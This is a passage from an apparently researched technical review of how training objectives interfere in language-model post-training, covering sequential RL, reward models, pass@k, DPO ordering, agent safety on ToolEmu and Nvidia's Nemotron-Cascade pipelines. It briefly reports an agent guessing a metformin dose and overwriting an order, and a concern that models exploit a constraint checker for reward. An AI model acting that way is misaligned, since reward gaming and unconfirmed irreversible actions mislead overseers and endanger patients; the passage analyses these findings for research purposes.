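Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, by RL on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Each subject had 5,120 training examples. The reward depended on the share of tests passed for code, the correctness of the final answer for mathematics and question answering, and another model's judgement for creative writing. They also trained a specialist on each subject alone and one model on all four at once.

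| Model | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| After code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| After mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| After question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| After creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| After a short mathematics refresh | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |
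| Specialist in each subject | 66.84 | 52.67 | 63.31 | 86.24 |
| All four at once | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 |

The mathematics score fell by 8.83 points after the mathematics stage, and 6.59 of those points were lost during the question-answering stage. Scores in the other subjects barely declined. Further RL alone does not seem to harm mathematics, because a mathematics specialist trained for another 120 steps on creative writing scored 67.16 in mathematics, slightly more than before. The control is imperfect because the question-answering stage lasted 300 steps, but it suggests that question answering was the main cause of the decline.

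Training on question answering can also improve mathematics. When Ding and colleagues trained the starting model, which was weak at mathematics, on question answering alone, its mathematics score rose from 43.19 to 55.31. The same kind of training lowered the score of a model that was already strong at mathematics. Whether two objectives interfere therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned.

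The model trained on all four subjects at once scored two points below the mathematics specialist. This gap is weaker evidence of interference than it looks, because only a quarter of each of the model's batches was mathematics. By the chosen checkpoint, it had trained on about half as many mathematics problems as the specialist, counting repeats.

### What the gradients and neurons showed

During the joint run, the whole-model cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero. Ding and colleagues conclude that whole-model conflict cannot fully explain the fall in mathematics performance. This inference has a gap because they measured the cosines in the joint run, but the large fall happened in the sequential run. A conflict may have developed when the model was trained on question answering alone, and continued mathematics training may have prevented it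 in the joint run.

Some individual parts of the network showed consistent conflict and others consistent agreement. The cosines were small even in these parts, and Ding and colleagues treat them only as a hint that interference is local.

They next checked whether training on different subjects changed the same weights. In each specialist, 77–89% of the weights hardly changed. For each subject, they then took the 10% of neurons in every layer that had changed most, a neuron being a unit that combines its inputs into a single number. The overlap between two subjects, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was below 0.19 for every pair. This is low, but well above the 0.05 or so that two random sets would give.

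The most active neurons overlapped much more. The overlap between mathematics and question answering was 0.515, so about two-thirds of the top 10% of neurons for one subject were also in the top 10% for the other. Creative writing overlapped with the other subjects by only 0.263 to 0.296. Ding and colleagues infer that training on question answering damages mathematics by changing neurons that mathematics also uses, even if mathematics training barely changed them.

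The direction of the edits may determine whether sharing neurons helps or hurts. On neurons that both specialists changed heavily, the code and mathematics edits mostly pointed the same way, and training on code raised mathematics scores by 16 points. The mathematics and question-answering edits opposed each other in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21. However, training on question answering also raised mathematics scores above the starting model's, despite the opposing edits. The evidence is correlational and comes from six pairs of subjects, with one training run per model.

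### How orthogonal updates can do damage

The first-order formula for gradient conflict assumes that the gradient stays the same while the weights move. Ding and colleagues add the correction for its change. If δ is the total change in the weights during later training, the loss on the earlier behaviour changes by

ΔL = g · δ + ½ · δᵀ H̄ δ.

The first term is the first-order effect, where g is the earlier behaviour's gradient before the later training starts. In the second term, which captures curvature, H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. H̄ is the average of H along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, counting points near the start more heavily. A model that has just finished training on a behaviour usually has a small g, so the curvature term can dominate.

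Take an invented model with two weights, a and b, that has just finished training on mathematics. Moving them changes its mathematics loss by

0.05a − 0.01b + 50a² + 0.5b².

The loss curves 100 times as sharply along a as along b. Question answering then moves a by 0.1 and b by 0.5.

| Change in the weights | First-order term | Curvature term | Change in mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
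| One tenth of the update | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Full update with a put back | −0.005 | 0.125 | 0.120 |

The update is exactly orthogonal to the mathematics gradient, so the first-order formula predicts no damage to mathematics. Applying a tenth of the update does almost no damage, but applying all of it does a hundred times as much. Although a moved only a fifth as far as b, restoring a to its original value removes 81% of the damage. If question answering improves in proportion to the distance moved along the update, it keeps 96% of its gain after a is restored.

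Gradient conflict still matters when the loss is curved. By the end of the update, the mathematics gradient has grown from (0.05, −0.01) to (10.05, 0.49). If the question-answering gradient still points the same way, the cosine between the two is −0.24. This conflict was absent at the start and developed during the update, so a single early measurement would miss it.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a harmless task can weaken safety even if the first updates are orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety, because the curvature of the new task's loss can bend later updates towards them. The paper derives a loss of alignment that grows with the fourth power of training time, because a steady acceleration produces a drift proportional to time squared and the damage grows with the square of the drift. Doubling the training time would then multiply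 the damage by 16. The derivation assumes idealised gradient descent, so the exact power may not hold for a real model.

Ding and colleagues tested part of the curvature account. Before training on question answering began, they measured the curvature of the mathematics loss along a direction built from the question-answering edits they suspected of doing harm. This curvature was 4.5 times that along random edits spread over the same layers, but it had turned negative by the end of the training stage. The formula uses the average curvature over the whole path, which they did not measure, so they have not shown how much of the fall in mathematics performance came from curvature.

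### Refresh and rollback

If the damage is concentrated in a few sensitive directions, a little more mathematics training should repair it without undoing the rest. In the two-weight example, each gradient step of size 0.005 on the mathematics loss halves a's displacement and shrinks b's by about 0.5%. After five steps, 3% of a's displacement remains, compared with 98% of b's.

Ding and colleagues trained the final model on mathematics for another 135 steps. Its mathematics score rose from 57.66 to 66.04, close to the specialist's 66.84. Its scores for code and question answering rose slightly, and its creative writing score fell by about half a point. A model of the same size could therefore do nearly as well as each specialist on all four subjects, so most of the fall in mathematics was avoidable.

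The refreshed model also had the highest average of those compared, at 66.39, against 65.62 for training on all four subjects at once and 65.82 for a short refresh on all four. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps this small could be chance. The quick recovery is only modest evidence that the model had kept its mathematical ability in some hidden form, because the refresh was not dramatically faster than the original mathematics stage. The refresh added 8.38 points in 135 steps, and the original stage added 6.86 in 180.

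A refresh can itself cause interference. When Ding and colleagues refreshed code after the mathematics stage, a few steps improved code with little loss in mathematics, but longer training visibly lowered mathematics scores. They also repeated the main experiment on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model from another family, where training on question answering lowered the mathematics score by only 0.58 points. A drop that small in a single run is weak evidence of interference.

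In the rollback experiment, Ding and colleagues took the model saved after the question-answering stage and, without any training, restored some of its weights to their values before that stage. They ranked neurons by the product of three measures: how active the neuron was in both subjects, how much question answering had changed it, and how far that change opposed the earlier mathematics edit.

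| Weights restored | Mathematics | Share of the 6.59-point loss recovered | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| Random 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| Top-ranked 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| Top-ranked 9.8%, including attention weights | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |

Restoring the selected weights changed the mathematics score, which is causal evidence that the edits to those weights had contributed to its fall. Question answering kept more than nine-tenths of the 1.82 points it had gained. The table has no random control for the 9.8% rollback, so it is unclear how much of the 57.4% depended on choosing the right weights.

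The experiment provides weaker evidence about why those edits were harmful. Ranking neurons by shared activity alone, with the same number from each layer, also recovered 20.4%. Leaving the conflict term out of the full score cut the recovery to 9.6%, but that difference is only 0.72 points on the mathematics score, which the random rollback moved by 0.41. Results this close cannot establish that opposing edits are what makes sharing neurons harmful.

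### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

The same question arises for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on preference data collected by Bai and colleagues. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2 on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with three runs of each combination. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on.

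| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.32% | 70.62% | 64.42% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.76% | 72.28% | 68.54% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.53% | 73.75% | 73.17% |
| GPT-2 Small | 69.20% | 70.26% | 64.89% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 71.31% | 72.04% | 68.17% |
| GPT-2 Large | 69.07% | 72.10% | 64.67% |

Every mixed model was less accurate than both of its specialists. The smallest SmolLM2 mixed model trailed its weaker specialist by 5.9 points, and the largest by only 0.6. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that larger reward models handle both objectives better, although GPT-2 Large was an exception.

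Tanwar and Atanasova also calculated retention, which is the share of test cases the mixed model judged correctly out of those that at least one specialist judged correctly. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It reached 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and fell to 0.24 on a set from LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer can look more helpful.

Low retention is partly due to how it is measured. On that LLMBar set, the harmlessness specialist was right 74% of the time and the helpfulness specialist 23%, so at least one of them was right in nearly every case. The mixed model was right 21% of the time, much like the helpfulness specialist. No single model could have matched both specialists, because they usually disagreed, so the low retention mainly reflects which one the mixed model resembled.

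Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the harmlessness specialist's success on such tests as resistance to misleading answers. A simpler possible explanation is that the specialist just marks down helpful-looking answers, which would also explain why it was right on only 18% of an easy set of instructions, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

### What happens when the shared neurons change

Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each specialist's own data. The helpfulness and harmlessness specialists shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. This overlap is correlational and may have little to do with the objectives. Both specialists started from the same pretrained model, so neurons that were already very active on most text would tend to appear in both sets.

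Ablation sets the neurons' activations to zero to test whether they matter. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while ablating the neurons linked to only one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared neurons therefore have a causal effect on the model's judgements. This doesn't yet show that sharing them causes interference, since ablating neurons that served both objectives well would also reduce accuracy.

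The ablation results in the specialists could mean that each objective suppresses the other, or just that ablation makes the model's choices more random. Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmlessness specialist lowered its accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest prompts that deserve a refusal, and raised it from 5.8% to 32.8% on prompts that deserve an answer. Both scores moved towards 50%, as they would if the choices became more random. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that ablation shrank the reward scores towards zero, which fits the second explanation.

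Patching, which copies the activations of selected neurons from a specialist into the mixed model, tests for conflict more directly. Tanwar and Atanasova patched from each specialist in turn and scored a task +1 if the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, so there was hardly any measured conflict.

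The patching result is causal evidence that activations from the two specialists can push a mixed model's harmlessness judgements in opposite directions through the same neurons. The claim that competition for these neurons lowers the mixed model's accuracy is still an inference. A stronger test would be to train a mixed model with separate neurons for each objective and check whether the loss of accuracy disappears.

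The results for individual models also complicate the claim, because the influence of the most active neurons is a poor guide to how much the objectives interfere. Ablating these neurons lowered the mixed SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 27.6 points, although that model had shown the least interference. GPT-2 Large had a much bigger gap between its mixed and specialist versions but lost only 5.4 points.

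The study's models include GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the largest has 1.7 billion parameters. Larger reward models may represent the two objectives more separately, as the small accuracy gap in SmolLM2-1.7B suggests. Reward models also only score answers, while an assistant has to write them, and the study doesn't show that an assistant would share neurons between the objectives in the same way.

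### Interference between prompts

Two prompts can interfere even when they belong to the same objective. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines interference using the gradients of the model's chance of success on each prompt. Two prompts interfere negatively if the inner product of their gradients is negative, so a small update that improves success on one tends to reduce it on the other. The covariance law leaves this effect out.

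They used the idea to explain a puzzle about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Some developers train for pass@k directly when a program can check the answers. This often raises pass@k but lowers pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Yet on any one prompt the two can only rise together. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

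and its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by

k · (1 − p)^(k−1),

which is never negative.

The conflict appears only when training averages over prompts, because the multiplier gives hard prompts far more weight. Barakat and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts that a very simple model can barely distinguish but that need opposite answers. The model succeeds 86% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% on the hard one. With k = 10, the multiplier is about 3.9 for the hard prompt and 0.0000002 for the easy one, so the easy prompt has almost no effect on training. One large training step raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

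If improving on hard prompts also helped with easy ones, giving the hard prompts extra weight would not harm pass@1. The gradients for pass@k and pass@1 conflict only when updates on the heavily weighted prompts would lower average pass@1 by enough to outweigh the effect of the other prompts.

To see whether this happens in practice, Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five runs, each with 2,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on 500 other problems and measured the cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients throughout training.

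| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07% | 83.80% | +0.032 |
| 125 | 69.79% | 84.48% | −0.066 |
| 250 | 69.19% | 85.01% | −0.154 |
| 375 | 68.46% | 85.03% | −0.133 |
| 500 | 67.67% | 85.45% | −0.246 |

Barakat and colleagues found that pass@1 fell by 2.40 points and pass@8 rose by 1.65, each with a margin of error of about half a point. Gradient conflict did track the drop in pass@1 here. In the same runs, the gradient cosine turned negative early and stayed negative during the decline. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' result, because a cosine that starts near zero can become strongly negative once one objective has moved the weights.

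The effect of pass@k on each prompt's weight follows mathematically, but the link between the negative cosine and the fall in pass@1 is correlational. The experiment has no matching run trained on pass@1, so it does not separate the effect of the pass@8 objective from that of further training on these problems. Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the weight of hard prompts or reducing it for those that interfere, but they leave those experiments to future work. If either change stopped pass@1 from falling with the rest of the training unchanged, that would be causal evidence for their explanation.

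## Training behaviours one after another, and whether the order matters

Ding and colleagues' question-answering stage showed that the same training can help one model and harm another, depending on what the model has already learned. The order in which developers train behaviours may therefore affect what the finished model can do.

### How to test for an order effect

To find out whether order matters for behaviours A and B, a developer trains one copy of a model on A and then B, and another copy on B and then A. Both copies get the same data and the same number of steps, and the developer scores both behaviours after every stage.

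The order effect is the difference between a model trained on behaviour A and then B and one trained on B and then A. It is easy to confuse with forgetting. If both models end up ten points below the best score on A, then training on B lowers that score by ten points and the order makes no difference.

For very small updates, order should hardly matter. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights, H_A and H_B the Hessians, and α the step size. A step on A shifts B's gradient to about g_B − α H_B g_A, so a step on A followed by a step on B moves the weights by

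−α g_A − α g_B + α² H_B g_A.

The opposite order gives the same expression with H_A g_B in place of H_B g_A. The two end points differ by α² · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B). This difference comes entirely from curvature and shrinks with the square of the step size. A real training stage moves the weights much further than one small step, so only an experiment can show how large the difference becomes.

In sequential DPO, each stage usually uses the model from the previous stage as its reference, so the scores logged in the second stage have a different baseline from those logged in the first. Developers can compare scores across stages only if they recompute them against one fixed model.

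### Four pairs of objectives in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, in this case about 1% as many parameters as the model has. They chose four pairs of objectives that they expected to relate in different ways:

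- Harmlessness and helpfulness from HH-RLHF, the preference data that Bai and colleagues collected. Fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped, and no pair of answers appeared with opposite labels.
- Harmlessness and helpfulness from PKU-SafeRLHF, where many harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer.
- Verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates each answer on several qualities.
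- Instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers in which both qualities tend to reward a good response.

The margin for each held-out pair of answers is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, always with the original Llama model as the reference. It is positive if training has widened the model's preference for the better answer. The accuracy score is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so the original model scores 50% by definition. This score can differ from the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. The test doesn't have the model write new answers.

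The table gives each behaviour's accuracy after one stage of training on it alone, and at the end of both two-stage runs.

| Dataset and behaviour | Only this behaviour | This behaviour first | This behaviour second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
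| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

When a model was trained on HH-RLHF for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, the second stage lowered its harmless accuracy from 67.0% to 61.4%. In the reverse order, the second stage lowered helpful accuracy from 66.1% to 55.4%. The model trained on harmlessness first finished with higher accuracy on both harmlessness (61.4% against 59.7%) and helpfulness (57.8% against 55.4%). These gaps of about two points could be chance, because each order was run only once and tested on 1,000 pairs per behaviour.

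The loss common to both orders is much larger. The behaviour trained second also scored well below what it reached when trained alone, because the earlier stage had lowered its score below the original model's. Harmlessness training left the average helpfulness margin at −0.508. Helpfulness training then raised the margin by 0.791, slightly more than the 0.731 it added when it came first, but the final margin was only 0.283. A developer who compared the final model with the model from the first stage would see the gain of 0.791 and overestimate how helpful the final model was.

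A strong objective can dominate a weak one whether it is trained first or last. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless accuracy stayed above 95% in both orders. Helpful accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4% when harmlessness training followed, and reached only 58.7% when helpfulness was trained last. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the harmlessness signal, which produced an average margin of 14.071 in one stage, compared with 0.925 on HH-RLHF.

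Of the datasets, HelpSteer2 best fits the usual expectation that a model best retains the behaviour it was trained on last. Verbosity scored 3.8 points higher when trained second, and coherence scored 2.8 points higher. The test sets are even smaller here, at 527 and 422 pairs.

Instruction following and honesty helped each other on UltraFeedback. Training on instruction following alone brought honesty to 84.3%, higher than the 82.4% from training on honesty itself. The two sets of labels probably reward much the same general quality. If so, the second stage partly continued the training on the first objective.

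### What the averages hide

Average margin and accuracy can move in opposite directions. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230 while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. This can happen when a minority of pairs gain a lot and a larger number fall slightly below zero. A developer who tracked only the average margin would have concluded that helpfulness had improved.

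Bhandari and colleagues also followed individual pairs from one stage to the next, measuring preference by average log-probability per token so that long answers didn't count for more. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training reduced the preference for the more helpful answer in about 60% of pairs and increased it in 39.3%. They sorted the pairs by how strongly the model had preferred the better answer after the first stage. On average, this preference barely changed in the quarter of pairs where it had been weakest, but fell by 0.093 in the quarter where it had been strongest.

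Some of that pattern may come from the sorting, because pairs that score highest in one measurement tend to score lower in the next if part of the high score was luck. This effect can't explain the UltraFeedback results, where the strongest quarter gained most. It gained 0.805 when instruction following was trained first and 1.027 when honesty was, while the weakest quarter gained 0.106 and 0.019. A second stage that strengthened every existing preference in proportion to its strength would produce this result.

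Conflicting gradients don't seem to explain the losses. During each second stage, Bhandari and colleagues compared the current gradient with the earlier objective's gradient on a fixed batch, and the average cosine similarities ranged from −0.007 to +0.028. The highest came from the PKU-SafeRLHF run in which helpful accuracy fell by 9.9 points. The size of the weight change doesn't seem to explain the losses either. The second stage changed the LoRA weights by 4.5% to 16.1% of their size at the end of the first stage, and the largest change was on UltraFeedback, where neither behaviour declined.

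These measurements fit the curvature account, in which orthogonal updates can still do damage, but they are weak evidence for it. Each run had only five to eight readings, which covered only the LoRA weights. A gradient from one small batch is also noisy, and in a space of 84 million parameters, noise is nearly orthogonal to almost any direction. A real but modest conflict could therefore produce a cosine near zero.

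### Safety and helpfulness in agents

A strong safety objective also dominated in a study of agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores each attempt's safety and helpfulness separately, from 0 to 3.

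Most of the requests are legitimate, and the danger comes from how the agent carries them out. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

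Plaut had planned to test whether helpfulness training would make four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters less safe. But all four were already unsafe on ToolEmu, because they usually acted at the first opportunity. He therefore trained them on safety before helpfulness, and also ran the two stages in the opposite order.

The preference pairs came from 27 models' attempts at the tasks, and the two attempts in a pair differed by at least two points on the quality being trained. Half of the tasks were for training and half for testing. Plaut used two evaluators, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, and always tested a model with the one that hadn't scored its training data, to guard against models learning one evaluator's quirks.

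He measured how much of the safety training survived with

persistence = (S_SH − S_H) / (S_S − S_H).

S_SH is the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, S_H is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_S is the score after safety training alone. A persistence of 1 means that helpfulness training undid none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it undid all of it. For Microsoft's Phi 4 at one setting, S_SH was 2.39, S_H was 1.55 and S_S was 2.66, so persistence was (2.39 − 1.55) / (2.66 − 1.55), or 76%.

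Safety appears to persist much better than helpfulness. Safety persistence averaged 84% across the four models at both of the KL strengths that Plaut tried. Helpfulness persistence, when safety training came second, averaged 11% at one strength and 4% at the other.

The underlying scores seem to support a simpler interpretation. The table shows Plaut's published results for the weaker KL penalty (β = 0.05), averaged over the four models and two evaluators.

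| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

The two orders gave similar results, within 0.11 points on safety and 0.04 on helpfulness. Safety training had a large effect whether it came first or second. Helpfulness training on its own didn't raise average helpfulness, and it lowered Llama's from 2.26 to 1.95. Because helpfulness training changed so little, it couldn't erase much of an earlier stage, and a later stage had little of its effect to preserve.

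Plaut acknowledges that his helpfulness training may have been ineffective, though he doubts it. The same training raised helpfulness from 1.48 to 1.62 in models that had already had safety training, which suggests it had some effect. The 84% figure is good evidence that this particular helpfulness stage left most of the safety gain intact, but weak evidence about what a stronger one would do.

### Why joint training stayed on the same line

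Plaut also plotted how much each model's safety and helpfulness scores changed from those of its starting model. The more safety a model gained, the more helpfulness it lost, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Models trained on both qualities at once fell on the same line.

The failure of joint training is surprising because its data contained no conflicts. A pair qualified only if the preferred attempt's average across the two scores was at least two points higher, so the two differences had to add up to at least four. Neither score can differ by more than three points, so the preferred attempt was at least one point better on each, and every pair would pass the Reward Consistency filter.

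The data also included good strategies. An agent that gathers information with its tools and then acts safely typically scores 3 for both safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one of the 27 models that supplied attempts, averaged 2.35 for safety and 2.54 for helpfulness.

The line is still weak evidence of an unavoidable trade-off. Because few attempts did well on both objectives, the joint datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each single objective. Plaut made three passes through them instead of one, which only partly made up for the shortage. GPT-5.1 may also be much more capable than the models in training, so a small model might not be able to match its scores. Training on a larger joint dataset, or using RL on the models' own attempts, might produce a model that scores above the line.

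### Nvidia's five-stage pipeline

Nvidia has published scores after every stage of a much longer sequence. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with SFT and then five RL stages, a method they call Cascade RL. The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter "unified" model, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests, LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software.

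| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

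Wang and colleagues trained their model on general skills before specialised ones, so that broad training couldn't overwrite narrow abilities. They started with human preferences because that stage made the answers less wordy and repetitive, which let the model finish more of its reasoning within the length limit. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose by 10.5 points during this stage, although the training data contained no programming prompts.

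The same stage cut the IFEval score by 20.7 points, by far the largest regression in the table. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to training prompts that resembled IFEval's and a reward model that favoured qualities people like even when the response broke an explicit instruction. The next stage used a program to check whether responses followed instructions, which raised IFEval to 90.4 but lowered ArenaHard by 2.1 points.

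That cost could have been larger, because a program that checks constraints ignores quality. A badly written summary earns full marks if it stays under the word limit. For the unified model, Wang and colleagues ran the instruction stage only in the mode without written reasoning, where they thought the model was less likely to exploit the checker. For models that always reason, they gave an answer no reward if it broke a constraint, and otherwise

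1 + σ(normalised preference score).

Among answers that follow the instructions, the preferred ones therefore receive a higher reward. Like Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward, this makes the reward for one objective depend on meeting the other, and it adds joint training to a sequential pipeline. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's ArenaHard score still fell by 3.6 points, while its IFEval score rose by 37.8.

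Filtering prompts also limited the damage between stages. Wang and colleagues removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from the preference stage because the reward model judged them less reliably than the checkers in later stages could. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

The table shows few losses after the instruction stage. The AIME 2025 score fell by 1.8 points between the mathematics stage and the end, but over the same stages it rose by 1.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and didn't change in the 14-billion-parameter one. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that most such changes are noise.

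They argue that RL resists forgetting because the model learns from its own answers, so old behaviours keep appearing and survive if they still earn reward. This applies only to behaviours that the current prompts elicit, and a stage of programming problems won't elicit comforting an upset user. Ding and colleagues also used RL, and their model still got worse at mathematics. The small losses in Nvidia's pipeline may be due as much to compatible rewards and careful filtering as to RL itself.

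### Why the second version changed the order

Nvidia's next model put instruction following before human preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, the training stages were, in order, instruction following, a mixture of compatible tasks, distillation from earlier checkpoints, human preferences, long documents, programming and software repair.

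Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The first is that instruction training could harm the qualities that people prefer, whereas their new preference training hardly affected instruction following. Instruction training should therefore come before preference training, which could then repair the harm. The second is that an early instruction stage produced a strong checkpoint to distil from later. The scores are consistent with the first reason. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench, a newer test of instruction following, after the instruction stage, and 82.9% at the end of training.

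In the first version, preference training lowered instruction-following scores by about 20 points. Wang and colleagues had suggested that a stronger reward model that writes out its judgement might prevent this, and the second version used one. It also cut the preference stage from 800 steps to about 30 and added a KL penalty. Any of these changes could explain why the drop disappeared, so the best order depends on how a developer trains each stage as well as on which behaviours the stages teach.

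Other findings changed between versions too. Wang and colleagues got their best results from preference training when half of each batch used written reasoning and half didn't. Yang and colleagues found that mixing the two modes severely damaged instruction following, and they used only written reasoning. They conclude that no single order is best for every model.

### Recovering losses from earlier checkpoints

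Even a well-chosen order left some regressions in the second version, and Yang and colleagues repaired them with distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher. The three teachers were earlier checkpoints of the same model: the SFT checkpoint for mathematics, a preference-trained checkpoint for open-ended requests, and one from the end of the mixed-task stage.

The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of prompt scores every token y_t in it:

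a_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t),

with both probabilities conditional on the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the score is log 2, or 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is −0.69 and the token becomes less likely. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can't tell the model which step went wrong.

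Distillation worked in few steps. In a run on mathematics alone, it raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps. On the hard prompts in a newer version of ArenaHard, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while preference training reached 80.7 after 160. The second comparison overstates distillation's advantage in steps, because the 52 steps exclude the teacher's own preference training.

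The order of training matters less when developers save checkpoints, because a behaviour that a later stage damages still exists in an earlier model. Developers can also train behaviours on separate branches from one starting point and combine them afterwards, as Yang and colleagues did with their preference teacher.

### Which ordering claims have been tested

Five training stages can be ordered in 120 ways, and seven in 5,040. Developers can't try them all at full scale, so they choose an order using a few comparisons and a good deal of judgement.

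| Ordering claim | Evidence given |
|---|---|
| Version 1: preferences before instruction following | A reversed run gave "much worse" results; no scores |
| Version 1: instruction following before mathematics | Mathematics straight after preferences gave "very similar" results; no scores |
| Version 1: preferences before mathematics and programming | Early runs used the opposite order, which the developers later dropped; no scores |
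| Version 1: mathematics before programming | An argument, based on the team's earlier research |
| Version 1: software repair last | An argument that specialised skills should follow general ones |
| Version 2: instruction following before preferences | An argument from observed side effects, with no comparison run cited |

The best-supported claim is that preference training should come before instruction training in version 1, but version 2 reversed that order. The training had changed between versions, so both results can be right, but an ordering rule may transfer poorly to the next model. Without scores, "much worse" could also mean a loss on one benchmark or on all of them.

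### One after another or all at once

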